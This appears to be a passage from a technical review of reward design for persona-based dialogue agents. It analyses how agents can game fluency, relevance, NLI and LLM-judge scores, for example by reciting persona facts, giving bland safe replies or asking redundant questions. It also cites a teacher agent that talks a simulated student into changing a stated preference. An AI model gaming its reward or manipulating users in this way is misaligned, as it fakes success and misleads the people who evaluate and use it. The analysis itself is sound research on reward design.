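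Liu and colleagues use the same symbol, $\theta$, for the classifier and for the agent's parameters, which reinforcement learning changes. They call the classifier "well-trained" but do not say whether a frozen copy scores the replies. If the classifier changes with the agent, the same reply in the same conversation may get a different score later in training.

Policy gradient treats the reward as a fixed number and changes only the probability of the reply, so it would not directly train the scorer to be lenient. But the classifier takes its input from layers that those updates alter, so its scores could still drift. The drift was probably small in P² Bot, because self-play used only 2,000 dialogues and a learning rate about one-sixtieth of that in supervised training. The share of real replies ranked first also stayed between 68.4% and 68.7%. Those candidates were human-written, however,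 so the figure doesn't rule out drift in the scores of the agent's own replies. Scoring with a frozen copy of the classifier and the layers beneath it would prevent drift but use some extra memory.

Khandelwal (2021), in *WeaSuLπ*, shares parameters on purpose. The agent and three scorers learn together on one BERT-based network:

- The *relevance* scorer splits a dialogue in two and judges whether the halves belong together. For negative examples, Khandelwal replaces one half with a piece of another dialogue or shuffles the turns within it.
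- The *coherence* scorer identifies an utterance that doesn't belong, after Khandelwal has replaced it with a random one or shuffled its word pairs.
- The *flow* scorer learns to make the agent's last two utterances more similar to each other than to a random utterance.

The shuffled word pairs improve on P² Bot's distractors because they train the scorer on broken sentences. The flow scorer is more questionable. Khandelwal intends it to keep the conversation moving forward, but its formula gives higher scores to similar consecutive turns, which Li and colleagues' information flow term penalised. An agent that repeated itself exactly would get the maximum cosine similarity. A separate rule limits this problem by ending a simulated dialogue when consecutive utterances match by more than 80%.

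Khandelwal uses the three scores to sort the agent's simulated replies into categories, rather than as the reward itself. Replies with at least 0.8 on every score go into the top category, along with real human replies. Those with scores between 0.6 and 0.8 go into the next, and the rest go into the lowest. A reward model then learns to favor the upper categories over the lowest, and its updates alternate with the agent's. The reward model is therefore trained on the agent's own mistakes, which are absent from the random human utterances used to train P² Bot's classifier. However, the labels come from the scorers, not from people, so if the scorers overrate word overlap, the reward model will learn to do the same.

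### Recognising a good reply and producing one

Liu and colleagues measured what the classifier task contributes by removing it from supervised training. On rephrased personas, the results were:

| Version of P² Bot | Real reply ranked first | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without the classifier task | 17.6% | 18.11 |
| Supervised, with the classifier task | 68.7% | 18.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on fluency | 68.4% | 18.32 |
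| Reinforcement learning on fluency and coherence | 68.6% | 18.41 |

The classifier task made the model far better at recognising the real reply, but the F1 of the replies it generated hardly changed. Adding the coherence reward raised F1 by only 0.09, close to the standard deviation of 0.07 across five runs of the full model. The reward also had a low weight in the sum, so a large effect would have been surprising.

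F1 could fail to measure a real improvement, because a coherent reply need not share any words with the human's reply. But any improvement may well be small, because the agent's beam search kept only two partial replies at each step, which gave the classifier few candidates to choose from. Those candidates were probably also on similar topics, and a classifier trained to reject random distractors is least useful for choosing between replies on similar topics.

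An agent can be very good at picking out the real reply and still often produce an incoherent one. With the original personas, TransferTransfo, which was trained with a next-utterance classifier, ranked the real reply first 82.1% of the time, compared with 17.3% for Lost in Conversation. Yet crowdworkers gave 41.7% of TransferTransfo's replies the lowest grade, meaning grammatical but not coherent with the context, compared with 26.3% for Lost in Conversation and 18.9% for P² Bot. The systems also differ in other ways, including their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the classifier's effect.

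## Scoring one utterance against the persona

A coherence classifier that receives the persona may favour replies that mention it, but does not check whether those replies are true of the character. A separate persona score measures that, and researchers have computed it with three kinds of model. Relevance scorers measure whether an utterance shares a subject with the persona. Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers predict whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Large language model (LLM) judges are prompted to grade whether a line fits the character. An agent can game each kind in a different way.

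### Relevance: P² Bot's Receiver

Liu and colleagues call their persona scorer the Receiver. It has two encoders, one for utterances and one for persona sentences, and both start from BERT. Each encoder averages the vectors of a sentence's tokens into a single vector of $d$ numbers. The relevance of utterance $n$ to persona sentence $k$ is the scaled dot product of their vectors:

$$U_{n,k} = \frac{h_n \cdot w_k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

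PERSONA-CHAT does not record which utterance expresses which persona sentence, only which persona each speaker had. The researchers therefore combine all the pair scores for a dialogue into one total, $c$, and train the Receiver to give the speaker's real persona a higher total than a random one:

$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\; 0.4 + c_{\text{random}} - c_{\text{real}}) + 0.0001 \sum_{n,k} |U_{n,k}|$$

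The first part falls to zero once the real persona scores at least 0.4 higher than the alternative. The second pushes most pair scores towards zero, because an utterance usually relates to at most one persona sentence.

A plain average would be a poor way to combine the scores, since raising it also means raising the scores of unrelated pairs. Liu and colleagues use a weighted average that favours the best match:

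$$\text{Agg}(U_n) = \frac{\sum_k e^{U_{n,k}/\tau}\, U_{n,k}}{\sum_k e^{U_{n,k}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ falls from 10 to 0.5 during training. Suppose an utterance scores 2 against one persona sentence and 0 against four others. At a temperature of 10 the result is 0.47, close to the plain average of 0.40. At 0.5 it is 1.86, close to the maximum. Training therefore starts by adjusting all the pair scores and gradually concentrates on the strongest. The total $c$ is the mean of these values over the speaker's utterances, while the persona score in reinforcement learning uses the value for one utterance.

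To test the Receiver, the researchers gave it a dialogue and 32 personas. It picked the speaker's persona 93.8% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a simple information-retrieval method. With rephrased personas, the Receiver scored 78.2% and the simple method only 9.7%, so the Receiver had learned more than word matching. For example, it connected "I volunteer at the local pool" with "I love being in the water".

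However, this test used whole dialogues, and the reward depends on single utterances, which contain much less evidence. A second test measured how high the Receiver ranked the persona sentences relevant to a dialogue. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, was 37.5%, or 16.6% with rephrased personas. Liu and colleagues describe it as an average over all the relevant sentences, so 37.5% is better than it looks. With five relevant sentences, even a perfect ranking would score only about 46%. Random guessing scored 0.2%, which implies a pool of thousands of sentences. The drop on rephrased personas is a clearer sign of weakness than the 37.5%.

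Relevance is also different from consistency. If the persona includes "I love dogs", the Receiver would probably give "I hate dogs" a high score because it is on the same subject. Liu and colleagues did not test the Receiver on contradictions, so this is an inference from how it was trained. The wrong persona in each training example was chosen at random and would seldom mention dogs. Any remark about dogs was therefore evidence for the persona that mentioned them, and training gave the Receiver little signal to distinguish loving dogs from hating them.

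In the human evaluation of P² Bot, crowdworkers gave 26.2% of its replies the top grade, which was for consistency with the persona, compared with 4.3% for TransferTransfo and 3.0% for Lost in Conversation. But the scale had no grade for contradicting the persona, so a coherent reply that contradicted it could get the same grade as one that ignored it. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether P² Bot contradicts its persona less often than the other two systems.

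An agent could also get a high score by restating one persona sentence in every turn. Adding a second persona sentence would raise the score little, because the weighted average is already close to the best match. Repetition does not lower the score, because an utterance's score does not depend on the partner's question or anything else said before.

### Entailment and contradiction

An NLI classifier can, in principle, distinguish a reply that contradicts the persona from one that is relevant and true. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang et al., 2020) gives an example in which the persona is a 12-year-old girl and the partner asks her age. One agent answered "I'm 30 years old", which is as relevant as the right answer but contradicts the persona.

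Like Mesgar and colleagues, they trained their classifier on Dialogue NLI, which has about 310,000 training pairs of sentences from PERSONA-CHAT. People labelled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For instance, "My dad is a priest" contradicts "Since my dad is a mechanic we had mostly car books".

Mesgar and colleagues' classifier, built on BERT, takes a persona fact $f_i$ and a reply $r$ and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. The persona score adds up the entailment probabilities $P_e$, subtracts twice the contradiction probabilities $P_c$, and divides by the number of facts:

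$$R_{\text{persona}} = \frac{1}{|p|} \sum_{i=1}^{|p|} \left[ P_e(f_i, r) - 2\,P_c(f_i, r) \right]$$

The researchers doubled the penalty for contradiction because a neutral reply can be acceptable, while a contradiction is a serious error. With five facts, a reply that entails one of them with probability 0.98 and is neutral to the rest scores about 0.20. Entailing two scores about 0.39, so the agent can raise its reward by fitting as many facts as it can into each reply. Entailed facts can also offset contradictions. A reply that entails two facts and contradicts a third, all with probability 0.98, scores zero, the same as a neutral reply.

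One of Mesgar and colleagues' sample replies shows how an agent rewarded for matching its persona may bring up persona facts unprompted. The persona says the speaker has two dogs. When the partner mentions cooking, the agent trained on the full composite reward answers "i love to cook , i have 2 dogs ." Although nobody had asked about dogs, the researchers present the reply as a success because it gets the number of dogs right.

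Song and colleagues count only the strongest entailment and the strongest contradiction:

$$R_{\text{persona}} = \max_i P_e(f_i, r) - \max_j P_c(f_j, r)$$

With the maximum, a second fact adds nothing to the score, so listing several at once is no longer rewarded. Mentioning one still is, and that fact now adds 0.98 instead of 0.20. The maximum also creates a problem with contradictions, because once a reply contradicts one fact, contradicting the others doesn't increase the penalty.

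People often talk about something other than their persona, and neither formula accounts for this. Song and colleagues found that 48.00% of human replies in PERSONA-CHAT entailed a persona sentence and 1.16% contradicted one, so about half of human replies would earn close to nothing. An agent that mentioned its persona in every reply would score far above a human, just as an agent can score above human text on fluency.

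### How accurate the NLI scores are

Mesgar and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 89.50% of the Dialogue NLI test pairs and 93.60% of a subset that three people had annotated. Always choosing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time. The pairs come from human utterances, so the classifier may do worse on an agent's output. An agent trained on this score alone produced replies that just repeated "hunting", which suggests that the classifier can predict entailment even when the reply is not a sentence.

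They also compared the classifier with seven human judges, who labelled replies to 100 dialogues.

| | Consistent | Contradictory | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, supervised agent | 11.14% | 1.82% | 87.04% |
| Classifier, reward-trained agent | 14.81% | 1.75% | 83.43% |
| Judges, supervised agent | 43.71% | 17.71% | 38.58% |
| Judges, reward-trained agent | 52.71% | 14.00% | 33.29% |

The judges labelled each reply once, against the whole persona, while the classifier labelled every pair of a reply and a fact, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. For example, a reply that entails one of five facts counts as one consistent pair and four neutral ones. Mesgar and colleagues conclude that the classifier calls too many replies neutral because it lacks common sense, but some of the difference may come from this way of counting.

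If every consistent or contradictory reply involved exactly one fact out of five, the judges' labels for the supervised agent would translate into 8.7% consistent, 3.5% contradictory and 87.7% neutral pairs. The classifier labelled almost the same share neutral, but it found more entailments and only about half as many contradictions. Some of the missing contradictions may be with the earlier dialogue, which the judges also considered but the classifier did not receive. Still, the comparison suggests that missed contradictions are the bigger problem, and those are the errors the doubled penalty should prevent.

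With the reward, the share of replies that the judges labelled consistent rose by 9 percentage points, while neutral replies fell by 5.29 points and contradictory ones by 3.71. The reward thus made the agent mention its persona more often, with a smaller effect on contradictions. In cases where the supervised agent had given a consistent reply, the judges found the reward-trained agent's reply contradictory 14.82% of the time. Mesgar and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have mistaken some contradictions for entailments, or that the other scores outweighed the persona score.

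Detecting some contradictions requires knowledge of how the world works. In one persona, the speaker does not believe in God and says "my wife left me and took my children", yet the reward-trained agent replied "i like to go to church to sing with my wife".

A more accurate classifier may not improve the agent much. Song and colleagues trained one agent with a simple recurrent classifier, 81.26% accurate on Dialogue NLI, and another with a BERT classifier, 89.14% accurate. The first agent's replies entailed the persona 18.71% of the time and contradicted it 5.93% of the time, compared with 19.07% and 5.56% for the second. The best figures for other agents were 14.62% entailment and 9.00% contradiction.

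Song and colleagues used a third classifier for this comparison to avoid grading the agents with the model used to train them. However, it was also trained on Dialogue NLI, so it may have picked up some of the same mistakes. Their grading rule also hid some contradictions, because a reply that entailed one persona sentence counted as entailment even if it contradicted another. Five human judges checked 150 pairs from each of the classifier's categories and agreed with it reasonably well overall, though the researchers report only that "more than half" of the pairs it labelled as entailment had an average human score on the entailment side of the scale.

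The other component of Song and colleagues' reward is a naturalness classifier that learns to tell human replies from the agent's and keeps learning as the agent changes. Without it, the BERT persona score still raised entailment from 13.23% to 17.13% and cut contradictions from 12.08% to 7.19%. But perplexity worsened from 34.5 to 41.3, and the proportion of distinct two-word sequences fell by more than a third. With the classifier, perplexity improved to 29.9 and the agent also became more consistent, so fluency and persona scores can improve together.

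An NLI score that only compares replies with the persona also misses some self-contradictions. If the persona does not mention siblings, the agent can claim to have a sister in one turn and to be an only child in the next, and both replies are scored as neutral.

### An LLM as the judge

Abdulhai and colleagues use an LLM judge because they expect trained classifiers to miss subtle contradictions. They wanted to simulate chat partners, students with preferred ways of learning and patients in therapy. Each chat partner has a life story of a few hundred words instead of five short sentences. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gives $J(x, y) = 1$ if a line $y$ is consistent with a reference text $x$ and 0 if it isn't. The researchers built three measures from these judgments.

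**Prompt-to-line consistency** compares each of the agent's lines $r_t$ with its persona $P$ and averages the results over $T$ lines:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

The judge receives the line without the rest of the conversation. It is instructed to interpret the intention behind the line and report whether that intention contradicts the speaker's background.

**Line-to-line consistency** compares each line with the agent's own earlier lines, which covers the case of the sister and the only child:

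$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because the score is a minimum, a conflict with any earlier line gives the new line a zero. The judge does not receive the persona here, so an agent that invents a new character and sticks to it can get full marks. As the test dialogues got longer, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell for two models while line-to-line consistency rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that depart from the persona tend to agree with one another.

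**Question-answer consistency** tests the agent's beliefs. The judge writes $K = 5$ multiple-choice questions about the persona, each with a reference answer $a_k$. The agent answers them after every turn, and the judge compares its answer $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ with the reference:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Under the definition, these answers come from the dialogue, but the prompt also includes the agent's life story. The agent could therefore look up the right answer even if it had said the opposite in conversation.

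The researchers trained only on prompt-to-line consistency, so their reward is a single score, not a composite. Their reward treats neutral lines quite differently than an NLI reward does. The table compares the scores five replies should get under each reward's definition, for a persona of five facts that include "I love dogs" and "I am a nurse". These scores hold if the NLI classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.98 and the judge makes no mistakes.

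| Reply | Receiver | Mesgar and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love my dogs." | High | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1 |
| "I love my dogs and I'm a nurse." | High | 0.39 | 0.98 | 1 |
| "I hate dogs." | Probably high | −0.39 | −0.98 | 0 |
| "I hate dogs, but I'm a nurse." | Probably high | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "That sounds lovely!" | Low | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The judge's score gives an agent no extra credit for reciting its persona. The agent's safest strategy is to say as little as possible about itself, because a polite remark gets full marks and every specific claim risks a zero. Models show signs of this trade-off even without training. In open-ended conversation, Mistral 7B had a prompt-to-line consistency of 0.955 and Llama 8B only 0.619, but Abdulhai and colleagues found Llama's dialogue much more diverse.

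### Training on the judge's decisions

Abdulhai and colleagues first used supervised learning on about 39,000 lines of dialogue generated by three language models. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. They gave the agent a reward for every line and did not train its conversation partner.

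PPO raised prompt-to-line consistency over the original Llama model by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These must be relative gains, because the original model already scored 0.619 out of 1 in conversation. A relative gain of 58.5% would put the trained agent at about 0.98. PPO also did better than both supervised learning alone and an offline method that learns from lines marked as good or bad. The gains lasted in dialogues of up to 60 lines.

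The same measure served as both the reward and the main test, so these figures mostly show that training raised the score it was optimising. Abdulhai and colleagues say that human ratings support the improvement, based on 10 samples for each kind of character. Two larger models scored 0.974 and 0.989 in open-ended conversation without this training, so chit-chat may now be too easy for the measure to be informative. The patient characters were still difficult for these two models, which scored 0.639 and 0.459 on them.

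To check the judge, the researchers asked thirty people to rate lines for consistency from 1 to 6, then reduced the ratings to consistent or inconsistent. For chit-chat, the judge agreed with people on 74.55% of prompt-to-line decisions, and people agreed with one another on 71.34%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.504 between the judge and people and 0.213 among people.

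Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the judge is more reliable than human raters, but people may also lack a shared, clear standard of consistency for the judge to meet. The paper also reports two different average kappas between judge and people, 0.400 in the text and 0.552 in the table. For question-answer consistency in chit-chat, the table lists 49.60% agreement with a kappa of 0.504. Kappa cannot be higher than the raw agreement on the same ratings, so either one of these numbers is wrong or they come from different data.

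Some of the judge's published decisions are questionable. One character, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works at a brewery, but the agent says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The judge rightly rejects that line. It also rejects a later one partly because Ethan "has no stated background in search and rescue or climbing", which treats a missing detail as a contradiction. It then accepts a line about his five years with the invented rescue organisation, probably because in isolation the line sounds like an environmentalist talking about a non-profit.

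In another example, the patient Alex has severe imposter syndrome and says he feels that "one wrong move" will bring everything down. The judge marks this as inconsistent because his persona includes attributing success to luck but not fear of failure. Fear of being found out is a typical part of imposter syndrome, so training on such decisions would discourage a realistic portrayal.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward assumes a fixed identity and may penalise people for changing their minds. They include an example of this but don't comment on it. Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind humour, eventually admits to his therapist that he is afraid of being exposed. The judge marks the admission as inconsistent, although a good therapist would hope for it. The researchers also list the small number of human raters as a limitation and suggest training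 on all three measures together.

### Biases in LLM judges

A judge of how well someone plays a character should at least be able to recognise the character. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do so, using dialogue from novels, screenplays and educational videos. A model received two turns and the profiles of several possible speakers, usually four, and had to identify who spoke the second turn or, for the videos, the audience level. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

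This gap exaggerates the problem for ordinary persona grading. The researchers chose wrong profiles that resembled the right one and discarded every case in which another language model, Qwen-max, assigned the correct answer more than 50% confidence, leaving 28,565 of more than 110,000 cases. The best models also nearly always had the right speaker among their first two choices. The more relevant finding, from Zhou and colleagues, is that models tend to focus on surface cues such as speaking style. If a judge does the same during training, an agent playing a fisherman could earn reward by using nautical slang while getting his life story wrong.

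More recent judges can score similarly to human raters. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of role-playing agents, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. Replacing GPT-5.1 with Gemini 3 Pro did not change the ranking of the systems.

Correlation across many answers can hide errors on individual ones. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared an LLM judge with one human annotator on a five-point scale for persona dialogues. Their scores were within one point of each other 94% of the time but identical only 64% of the time. That may be good enough to compare two systems over hundreds of dialogues, but policy gradient compares individual replies, so a one-point error can decide which of two replies becomes more probable.

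A judge's general reputation is also a poor guide. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, using 541,000 judgments, and some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. Many judges gave the same verdict when asked again but had a strong position bias, meaning the order of the answers affected their preference. Abdulhai and colleagues avoid this bias by grading one line at a time, but their method could still be consistently wrong in other ways. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that judges mix up criteria and that small changes to a text can change its score. A persona judge might therefore give extra credit for polished writing, which the fluency score already rewards.

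Unlike these tests, *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) examines replies from a model trained on a judge's scores, though in everyday conversations without personas. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to predict a person's next turn. A judge of the same size scored how closely the model's reply matched the meaning of the real one and how much of the real reply's information it included. The judge's score rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 for a version that reasoned before replying.

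Human annotators then chose between the model's replies and the real ones. They preferred the model's reply 36.5% of the time before the model was trained, and never after it was trained on the judge's score. Its replies had become long and over-accommodating, full of needless affirmations and side details. Supervised training on the real replies instead raised the preference rate to 47.25%.

The judge in this experiment was much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, and its request for complete information encouraged long answers. But it had the real human reply for comparison, which a persona judge lacks. Abdulhai and colleagues' judge is given only the persona and a single line, so it cannot distinguish an agreeable remark that answers the partner from one that merely avoids a contradiction.

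## Counting the persona score over future turns

If the persona score covers only the current utterance, an agent gets little reward for asking "what are your hobbies?", because the question reveals almost nothing about the asker's character. Liu and colleagues argue that such a question deserves some credit for the answer it prompts. The partner will very likely name a hobby, and the two speakers will then know each other better. P² Bot's persona reward therefore adds the scores of later utterances to the score of the current one.

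### The formula and its weights

In P² Bot's training dialogues, the partner speaks first in each turn and the agent replies. Let $r$ be the Receiver's score for an utterance against the persona of whoever said it. For the agent's utterance $a_n$ in turn $n$ of $N$, the reward is

$$R_3(a_n) = r(a_n) + \sum_{k=n+1}^{N} \left[ \gamma^{2(k-n)-1}\, r(x_k) + \gamma^{2(k-n)}\, r(a_k) \right]$$

where $x_k$ is the partner's utterance in turn $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ applies once per utterance, so the partner's next utterance has a weight of $\gamma$ and the agent's next one a weight of $\gamma^2$. Liu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and $N$ to 3, which gives these weights:

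| Agent speaks in | Present utterance | Partner, next turn | Agent, next turn | Partner, turn after | Agent, turn after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 1.9375 |
| Turn 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – | – | 1.75 |
| Turn 3 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 1 |

In the first turn, about 52% of the weight falls on the current utterance, 32% on the partner's later ones and 16% on the agent's own later ones.

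Liu and colleagues call mutual understanding of personas "a long-term goal throughout the whole dialogue", but the present utterance and the next two carry 90% of the weight. Longer dialogues would hardly change this, because at $\gamma = 0.5$ the weights add up to only 2 even in an endless dialogue. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 would give later utterances more weight, so that the present utterance would carry 24% at the first turn, but the reward would also depend more on chance events later in the dialogue.

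A question asked in the third turn gets no reward for its answer because the dialogue ends before the partner can reply. The agent can infer the turn from the length of the dialogue so far, so it could learn to ask questions in the first two turns and talk about itself in the third. Dialogues in PERSONA-CHAT average about 15 utterances, or seven turns per speaker, but self-play gives the agent no practice beyond the third turn. The closest it has come to those later turns is therefore a turn in which questions get no reward for their answers.

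### What the agent gains by asking and telling

Suppose a remark that matches its speaker's persona scores 2 and any other remark scores 0. Counting only the agent's utterance and the partner's next one, three possible replies compare as follows:

| Agent's reply | Partner's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "I love skiing." | "Cool." | 2 |
| "What are your hobbies?" | "I play guitar." | 1 |
| "I love skiing. What are your hobbies?" | "I play guitar." | up to 3 |

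A question on its own scores half as much as a disclosure, so the formula would not train the agent to only ask questions. The highest-scoring reply discloses something and then asks a question. It may score less than 3, because the Receiver averages over the tokens of the utterance and the question could dilute the match. Neither the disclosure nor the question has to follow from what the partner just said.

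The agent also gains by steering towards subjects in either persona. It can see its own persona but not its partner's, so its safest question is a general one like "What are your hobbies?", which should suit almost any character in PERSONA-CHAT and can be asked in every conversation. An agent whose persona mentions skiing can also ask "Do you like skiing?", which would probably get a good relevance score without disclosing anything.

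Discounting also favours early disclosure. In the reward for the present utterance, a persona fact has a weight of 1 if the agent states it now, but only 0.25 if the agent saves it for its next turn. The agent loses nothing by disclosing a fact early, since it can still earn credit by repeating it.

The agent is also rewarded for drawing out the same facts about its partner repeatedly. If it asks about hobbies again and the partner mentions the guitar again, the agent gets the same credit as before. Liu and colleagues found that P² Bot sometimes asks redundant questions, and they suggest that badly chosen settings in the reward may be the cause. Lowering $\gamma$ or the weight on the persona reward would reduce the reward for redundant questions, but it would reduce the reward for useful ones by the same proportion, because the formula has no term that distinguishes a new answer from an old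 one.

The reward may not be the only cause, since the crowdworkers' instructions told them to ask questions and the agent first learned by imitating them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on rephrased personas, adding the persona reward to the other two raised F1 from 18.41 to 19.08 and BLEU, which measures shared phrases with the human reply, from 0.61 to 0.75, the largest gains from any part of the reward. But the persona reward combined present and future scores, so the comparison does not show how much the future scores contributed. Training another agent with $\gamma = 0$ would separate the two.

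### COSPLAY: rewarding each subject once

Xu and colleagues designed COSPLAY because they found that persona-trained agents, including P² Bot, had become self-centred. In one example, the user likes music and plays the guitar, and an earlier agent replies "I love to sing songs" instead of asking about the guitar.

Their reward represents personas and dialogue as sets of concepts, which are single words such as "guitar". Let $S$ be the concepts in the agent's persona, $P$ those in the partner's, and $F$ those in a simulated future dialogue of three turns. The recall score is the share of persona concepts that come up:

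$$S_{\text{rec}} = \frac{|F \cap (S \cup P)|}{|S \cup P|}$$

A persona concept also counts if the dialogue contains a closely related one, as measured by distance in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. Each concept counts only once, no matter how often it comes up or who mentions it, so repeating "I love skiing" doesn't raise the score further. Later turns aren't discounted, so a concept adds the same amount wherever it appears in the simulated future.

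This removes the reward for repetition but not the one for talking about oneself. The agent can see its own concepts but has to draw out its partner's, which helps explain why COSPLAY rambled about itself when trained on recall without coherence. Xu and colleagues added a coherence score with two equal parts, which measure how well the agent's reply follows from the dialogue and how well the partner's next utterance follows from that reply. An agent therefore loses reward if its reply gives the partner nothing sensible to respond to.

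A further term, the common ground reward, favours subjects close to both personas:

$$R_{\text{com}} = \frac{1}{d(F, S) + d(F, P)}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the concepts in two sets. If one speaker sings and the other plays guitar, "band" is close to both. But because $d$ is an average, any concept further away than the closest one lowers the reward. The highest-scoring dialogue would contain only one concept. The recall score instead rewards coverage, so the agent's range of subjects depends on the balance between the two scores.

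F1 rose from 19.28 to 19.58 when Xu and colleagues added the combination of recall and coherence to a fluency reward, and to 20.16 when they also added common ground. Crowdworkers rated COSPLAY's replies 4.35 out of 5 for engagement, compared with 3.98 for P² Bot, while consistency was almost equal at 4.37 and 4.31. However, under the instructions, raters could give the top engagement mark only to interactive replies built on common ground, so they applied much the same standard as the reward.

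Xu and colleagues also continued training to see what effect the reward would have. COSPLAY moved towards asking a question in every reply, and F1 eventually fell. Counting each concept once could not prevent this, because three turns are too few to use up two personas of at least five sentences each. They dealt with this by stopping training when F1 began to decline. This limits the drift, but it means they chose the stopping point using one of the measures they report.

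### Rewarding what the agent has learned

A more direct way to discourage redundant questions is to reward only the increase in the agent's knowledge of its partner. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, tested this with an agent that teaches simulated students. Each student prefers either stories or hands-on activities, and the teacher has to find out which. After each exchange, a fixed classifier estimates the probability $p_t$ of the student's true preference. The researchers compared two ways of turning this estimate into a reward:

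$$\text{level} = p_{t+1} - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{gain} = p_{t+1} - p_t$$

Suppose the first question raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, where it stays. The level reward is 0.4 in every turn, which adds up to 2 over five turns and 4 over ten. The gain reward is 0.4 in the first turn and zero afterwards. Over any conversation, the gains add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the agent cannot increase its total reward by asking again or talking longer. In training, agents with the level reward prolonged their conversations, while agents rewarded for the gain in log-probability did not.

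P² Bot's formula behaves like the level reward, because it gives credit for every persona-related answer, even if it adds nothing. A chit-chat agent could instead earn reward when the Receiver becomes more confident about which persona the partner has. A second mention of the guitar should then earn much less than the first.

The gain reward did not guarantee a better conversation, though. An LLM judge compared each agent with one trained without the extra reward. It preferred the agent with the gain reward 75.25% of the time for adapting to the student, but only 40.25% of the time for overall quality. The version based on log-probability did nearly as well on adaptation, at 74%, and better on overall quality, at 57.5%.

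### Scoring the whole simulated conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do not add up scores for separate utterances. Their agent helps users write documents, write code and solve mathematics problems. To evaluate a reply $m_j$, a program simulates possible continuations with a language model playing the user, scores each complete conversation, and averages the results:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\left[ R^*(\text{dialogue so far},\, m_j,\, \text{future} \mid g) \right]$$

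The conversation's score $R^*$ combines success at the user's goal $g$ with an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. It also deducts a penalty for the number of tokens the user reads and writes. P² Bot has no such penalty, so asking a question does not in itself lower its reward. Averaging over several futures also makes the reward for a question depend less on one lucky or unlucky answer.

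For document editing, Wu and colleagues compared scoring a reply immediately with looking one, two or three turns ahead. Looking ahead produced better documents and more efficient conversations, even when the immediate reward had the same components. They considered two turns the best compromise between performance and computation, so a short horizon like P² Bot's may be reasonable.

CollabLLM still asks too many questions in some situations. On a question-answering test outside its training tasks, it asked for clarification on 52.84% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.26% for the original model. It also asked for clarification on 27.68% of clear questions, up from 9.60%. The extra questions still seem to have been worthwhile, because in a study with 201 people, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original model and the work took 10.4% less time. One participant did complain,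 though, that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

A chit-chat agent could borrow the sampled futures and the length penalty, but it has no goal whose success could anchor the rest of the score. Its designers would have to rely on the judge's rating of engagement or on a persona score. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) applies a persona score to a whole dialogue. It trains simulated customers to match a profile by scoring how consistent everything the customer said is with that profile, then giving every turn the same score. Without discounting, early and late turns count equally. But a turn that revealed nothing scores the same as the turn that revealed the most, and only other rewards, such as one for avoiding repetition, distinguish them.

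### The partner who always answers

Any reward based on simulated turns depends on how the simulated partner behaves, and in P² Bot the partner's answers are part of the reward. The partner is a frozen copy of the supervised agent, so P² Bot learns which prompts make that particular model recite its persona. A person might be reluctant to list their hobbies for a stranger, or might get irritated at the third question, but the reward does not account for irritation.

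A simulated partner can also be too agreeable. Another of Wan and colleagues' rewards depended on how certain the classifier was about the student's preference, even if the classifier was wrong. In one conversation, a student says they love stories and the teacher replies "I actually prefer hands-on learning too". The student then says they learn best by doing things. The teacher has made the student easier to classify by changing their answer. The judge preferred this teacher to the one without the extra reward 96% of the time for students who liked hands-on work, but 0.5% of the time for those who liked stories.

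P² Bot is partly protected against this because the Receiver compares the partner's answers with the partner's real persona. But a relevance score could still be high if the agent talked a dog lover into complaining about dogs.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether gains made with a simulated user carry over to real people. They trained copies of one assistant with the same judges and changed only the simulated user. In the test, 283 people worked on writing tasks for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn. An assistant trained with a language model prompted to play the user beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, not a detectable improvement. One trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1% of the time.

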